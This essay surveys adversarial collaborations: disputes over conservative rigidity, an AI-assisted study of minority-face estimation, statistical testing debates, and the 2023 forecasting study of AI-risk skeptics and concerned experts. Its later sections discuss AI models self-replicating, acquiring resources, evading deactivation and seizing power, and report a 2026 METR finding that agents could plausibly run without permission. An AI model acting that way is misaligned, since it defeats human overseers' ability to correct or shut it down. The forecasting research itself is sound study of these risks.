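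The collaborators still agreed that moderates were the least rigid, that any especially rigid group was on the right, and that the effects were too small to be of much practical use. Having signed that, they would find it hard to go on making sweeping claims about closed-minded conservatives. But John Jost, who led both the best-known defence of right-wing rigidity and the 2009 reply to Tetlock and Mitchell, was not on the team. Anyone who trusts one of the 43 rejected measures can also say that the studies tested something else.

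### Minority faces, with help from AI

A collaboration published in June 2026 came closer to what Tetlock and Mitchell had in mind. People shown a display of many faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. Two camps had disagreed in the journal PNAS about whether people overestimate even more when the minority in the display is also a minority where they live. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought the camps together and used large language models to help organise the dispute.

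The models extracted the competing claims and arranged them to show where the camps really disagreed. They also drafted experiments to test those claims, which the human collaborators refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the same group was a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

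The camps' question was narrower than the one about rigidity, and a clear pattern of results would answer it. That probably helped more than the AI did. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their procedure with an adversarial collaboration run without AI, so they cannot say whether the models made the work faster or fairer. They suggest that a model could make it easier to start a collaboration and could serve as an impartial observer. A model would at least take over some of the preparatory work of an arbiter like Clark.

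### Enemies, incentives and politics

Clark and Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, debated the practical obstacles in *Adversarial Collaborations*, an exchange that the psychologist Lee Jussim published with his own replies. Ferguson likes the idea and has tried it a couple of times. But in many disputes, he said, scholars have worked hard to destroy each other, and it is a fantasy to think they would spend several stressful years working together. In his experience the method works best among people who like each other and don't mind being wrong.

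Jussim answered that this is a practical difficulty, not an argument against the method in principle. Reformers spent years or even decades calling for practices like preregistration before these caught on. The comparison is a little too favorable to adversarial collaboration, because a researcher can preregister a study alone, whereas an adversarial collaboration needs an opponent's consent. Jussim's own experience also supports Ferguson. He had found many stereotypes surprisingly accurate, while R. R. McCrae had found national stereotypes completely inaccurate. When McCrae invited him to collaborate, Jussim accepted partly because the invitation itself suggested there would be no hostility. In their joint papers, they found that stereotypes about age and sex were accurate but those about nationality were not.

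Clark also addressed hostility in a 2022 talk, *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, saying that in her experience enemies become friendlier as they work together. She also advised people to select their adversaries carefully, which partly concedes Ferguson's point. Isch and colleagues suggest that when the main proponents of a theory refuse to take part, organisers could recruit their less committed associates. The study could then go ahead, but the people who refused could still ignore it.

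Ferguson also worried about incentives. Academics fear humiliation, and journals favor hostile exchanges because readers enjoy them. Jussim and his co-authors recommend combining adversarial collaboration with registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its design, before anyone knows the results. The journal then can't reject a dull finding, and the opponents can't quibble later about what they had predicted.

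Jussim was using this combination to repeat a famous 2012 experiment, which had found that science faculty were biased against female job applicants. PNAS, which had published the original, rejected the proposal, but another journal provisionally accepted it. Jussim's side doubted that the bias would appear again, while their opponents thought it was more likely to, though probably in a weaker form. The team instead found a bias against men. Jussim expected most people who believed the original finding to ignore the new result.

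Ferguson also asked why anyone would work with an opponent they consider immoral if the result might lead to the wrong policy. Jussim had no direct reply, and Tetlock shares the concern. Tetlock told Berger that when two sides demand different amounts of proof, the difference is moral, and he was not sure how to resolve it. He and Mitchell had proposed that each side state in advance how much proof it requires, which would reveal the difference but not remove it.

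Even Jussim does not want the method to replace ordinary criticism. He strongly disagrees with Kahneman's remark that controversy is a waste of effort, because some mistakes are not empirical. He complains that one well-known paper allowed Stalin and Castro to count as conservatives on the grounds that they had tried to hold on to power. No experiment can test that classification, so critics have to rebut it in writing.

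### What counts as a good test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the idea of severe testing, which Clark, Jussim and their co-authors borrow in *American Scientist*. On this view, a claim is supported only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*, Mayo (2025) agrees that preregistration and open data do not guarantee such a test, and she welcomes adversarial collaboration. But she warns that opponents often disagree about what a good test is.

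Some researchers say that a hypothesis has passed a good test if the likelihood ratio favours it, the standard Tetlock and Mitchell used for their bets. Mayo does not think this is enough, because anyone who searches through enough results will find some that fit. If you run 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the one you report may fit your theory very well. Mayo therefore wants to know how often the whole procedure would mislead you, as well as how well the data fit.

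Opponents who agree on the analysis beforehand remove much of this danger, since neither can search for a flattering result later. They may still disagree about what the result means. Many Bayesians hold that once the data are in, it no longer matters how severe the test was. Axt and colleagues addressed this disagreement by running both Bayesian and conventional analyses. Mayo says that applying both methods is not the same as working out what each entitles you to conclude, and she has invited three of her Bayesian critics to work on that with her.

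A commenter on Mayo's post replied that having several schools of statistics is a strength, and that she was being a little negative about the alternatives to her own. Mayo answered that different methods suit different goals, and that her complaint was about people using the same words for different things. She does not expect the opponents to end up agreeing. She thinks outsiders who have to live with policies based on the research gain the most, because they see how fragile a finding is. For instance, they would know that 43 of the 44 measures failed to satisfy a panel of experts before they believed another headline about closed-minded conservatives.

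## The exchange between AI-risk skeptics and concerned experts

Tetlock has also tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about whether AI will wipe out humanity. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group he works with, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

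Some critics said the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments, or had not heard them from the right people. Others suspected that the experts talked mainly to people who agreed with them. To test these explanations, the institute brought a smaller group together for an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a peer-reviewed account followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

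### Eight weeks of discussion

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates, and the institute then searched more widely.

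Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators from the institute ran most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

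The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the skeptics caused hardly any of this change. Three of the six, including one who dropped from 60% to 30%, said they lowered their estimates because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the recent release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species died out after humans arose.

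At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The lists mostly matched, and Rosenberg and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. The skeptics' account of the concerned position did leave out one important argument, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary. The concerned group had argued that humanity will survive only if many things go right, which reverses the skeptics' main argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

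### Measuring what would change a mind

Most of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions that can be answered in the near term and whose answers should change someone's belief about the long-term question. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. They also considered some from the institute's Conditional Trees project, which uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. The institute turned the best ideas into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Nearly all had a deadline of 2030.

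For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened, P(U|C). These two estimates and their overall estimate of catastrophe, P(U), determine the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen. For example, a participant might think catastrophe is 25% likely, give an event a 20% chance, and lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened. They would then have to raise it to 29.7% if the event did not happen, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

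Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person can expect to learn from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version, since they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their published figures follow from this formula, where H is a standard measure of uncertainty and the logarithms are to base 10:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

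VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

The person in the example starts with an uncertainty of 0.244. This falls to 0.101 if the event happens and rises to 0.264 if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average is 0.2315, so the VOI is about 0.013. That is roughly 5% of what the person would learn from an infallible oracle about whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the concerned participants had a question in the set that was at least about this informative. For at least half of the skeptics, the best question provided nearly 10% of the information the oracle would, although at a 0.1% probability of catastrophe they had far less uncertainty to remove.

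Probability theory also limits how much people can expect to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. So the skeptics expect small updates partly because their initial estimates are low, which need not mean they are stubborn.

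Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to two people. It measures how much closer together they can expect to be once they know the answer:

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

D is the disagreement between two beliefs a and b. It adds up what each person would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's belief, if the other is right, which works out as:

D = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

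A positive VOD means that the answer should narrow the gap, and a negative one means that it should widen it.

### The best shared crux

The top-ranked question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, 49 would expect this question to narrow their disagreement more than any other. The runner-up ranked first for only seven pairs.

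Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the median pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

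The researchers weighted the two outcomes using a single probability of about 22%, the result of taking the geometric mean of the odds for Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. The VOD formula then gives an expected reduction in disagreement of 5.35%, which lowers the gap from 22.7 points to the published figure of 21.48. A simple weighted average of the two gaps in the table is about 21.7. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people found in two months should narrow the gap by about one point.

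If evaluators find the abilities by 2030, Yael becomes more worried and Blake barely changes their estimate, so the two end up further apart. If evaluators don't, Yael becomes slightly less worried and the gap narrows. The median skeptic would react much more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants said the finding would instead reassure them, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

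Many popular talking points turned out not to affect people's estimates of AI risk. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate based on whether the US economy grows by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government requires tests before companies release AI systems. For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named researchers in alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own estimates.

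The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to widen the groups' disagreement. The median skeptic would not change their estimate of the risk, whatever the answer. One said that these researchers think so differently that, since their views were unconvincing now, they should not carry weight later either. Concerned participants would lower their estimates sharply if the researchers became less worried, but they thought this unlikely, and would raise their estimates slightly if it did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants saw such changes of mind as a sign of new evidence and weren't simply deferring to their friends. Even so, neither group trusted the other's experts to recognise good evidence.

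### What did divide them

The groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

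The skeptics expected AI to take a long time to master the last few tasks, as it has with self-driving cars. They thought AI would need much better robots before it could seize power in the physical world, and that people would react to early signs of danger. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could act through computers or by bribing people, and that once it matched humans it would speed up its own development. They thought a very capable system would probably acquire goals that made humans an obstacle. Skeptics accepted that such goals are possible but saw no good reason to think them likely.

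This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about evidence. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about the future usually fail, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments because they thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new.

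The institute also asked about a wider set of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of such a disaster from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

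The two totals are close, but this doesn't show that the original dispute was only about dates, because the new question covers more kinds of harm as well as more time. For outcomes before 2100, counting more kinds of harm cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from well over 100 to less than 5, though the gap in percentage points grows. The groups also still disagree about mass death this century. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 1%.

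Several skeptics considered even their own low estimates alarming. One thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same policy response, since both are "too damn high". In Tetlock and Mitchell's terms, this person's threshold of proof is below 1%. The two groups might support the same policies without agreeing on the risk, but the institute did not ask participants to state their thresholds.

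### Who took part and what they were asked

Twenty-two people are too few to rank the cruxes precisely, and Rosenberg and colleagues say many of the questions are not reliably better than others. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, which is reasonable for studying a disagreement but means the results do not show how superforecasters or AI experts in general would respond.

The study recruited the concerned group partly through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, who also recommended some of the skeptics' reading. One network therefore had a large say in who made the case for AI risk and how they made it. But critics of the 2022 tournament had complained that the best advocates were missing, and asking people who take the risk seriously to name them was an obvious remedy. The study is a fairer test of that network's arguments than of all the arguments for concern.

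The institute asked everyone for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour, but the skeptics chose to work more hours than the concerned group. They also had extra reading and three question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts, so they had ample opportunity to be persuaded if exposure to the case for concern were enough. The concerned group had no equivalent reading or sessions on the case for skepticism, so their failure to move further towards the skeptics is weaker evidence that exposure to opposing arguments doesn't change minds.

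The most serious weakness is the wording of the questions. A participant estimating the risk "conditional on" new AI regulation might consider only the effect of the rules, which could make AI safer, or might also consider what must have happened for a government to pass them, which could be frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues think most people did the latter, so participants who became more worried did not necessarily think the rules were harmful. Another question asked about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

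The best shared crux has similar problems. One skeptic objected that a model might have the three abilities "only barely", and that the question doesn't require it to harm anyone. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong found parts of the resolution criteria confusing and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the rest.

People may also be bad at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would make little difference to their estimates, yet a few of them lowered their estimates substantially during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Kahneman had found something close to the opposite, that people explain away results they had agreed would count against them.

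### Are long arguments weak evidence?

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued mostly about the skeptics' distrust of multi-step reasoning. One suggested that this distrust reflects the burden of proof more than a style of thinking. AI has never wiped anyone out, so a skeptic need only point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it will happen.

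A superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament accepted this explanation but did not think it helped the concerned side. The superforecaster argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them, and that it is a bad sign for such an argument when careful people with good forecasting records spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. Another reader replied that these records come from geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several concerned participants have records as good or better. The superforecaster answered that the skeptics' own figure of about 1 in 1,000 might well be wrong, and that the criticism was only of how persuasive the case for concern is.

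A participant objected that the institute had chosen these superforecasters for their skepticism, so the fact that they didn't change their views is little evidence about superforecasters in general. The reply was that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been chosen for skepticism, and they had not changed their views either. One of the two domain experts in the skeptic group added that the result is still somewhat informative, since many hours of debate could have exposed flaws in the skeptics' early thinking.

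The superforecaster's point is a good reason to distrust any single detailed story of how AI kills everyone. It is a weaker reason for a low overall estimate, because a long chain of steps can be made to support either side. A concerned participant called Teshi described the two approaches as "default-success" and "default-failure". Suppose there are four steps, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, so the chance of all four happening is below 1%. If extinction requires all four, the risk of extinction is below 1%, but if survival requires all four, the risk is above 99%. The multiplication is equally valid in both cases, so the skeptics still need a reason to treat survival as the default. They cite history, and the concerned group replies that history contains no comparable technology.

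### Forecasts and events since 2023

The first short-term results from the 2022 tournament bear on whether change is usually slow. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

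This is evidence against the superforecasters' expectations about the pace of AI, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology. Across all the questions, their accuracy was nearly identical, and neither did better than extending current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy on these questions is no reason to trust either group's estimate of that risk by 2100.

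Superforecasters have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

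This panel was different from the 2023 group, and the published results contain no estimates of existential risk. The 2023 skeptics and concerned participants had also agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, so superforecasters could come to expect it sooner and still think extinction very unlikely.

The shared crux had not clearly been met by mid-2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without permission, but could not have withstood a determined effort by the company to shut them down. The crux requires evaluators to conclude that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild", so a finding about agents inside companies does not settle it. But METR expected more robust rogue operations to become substantially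 more plausible within months. If evaluators find before the end of 2030 that models have the abilities the crux requires, Blake and Yael's forecasts imply that they will disagree more than in 2023.
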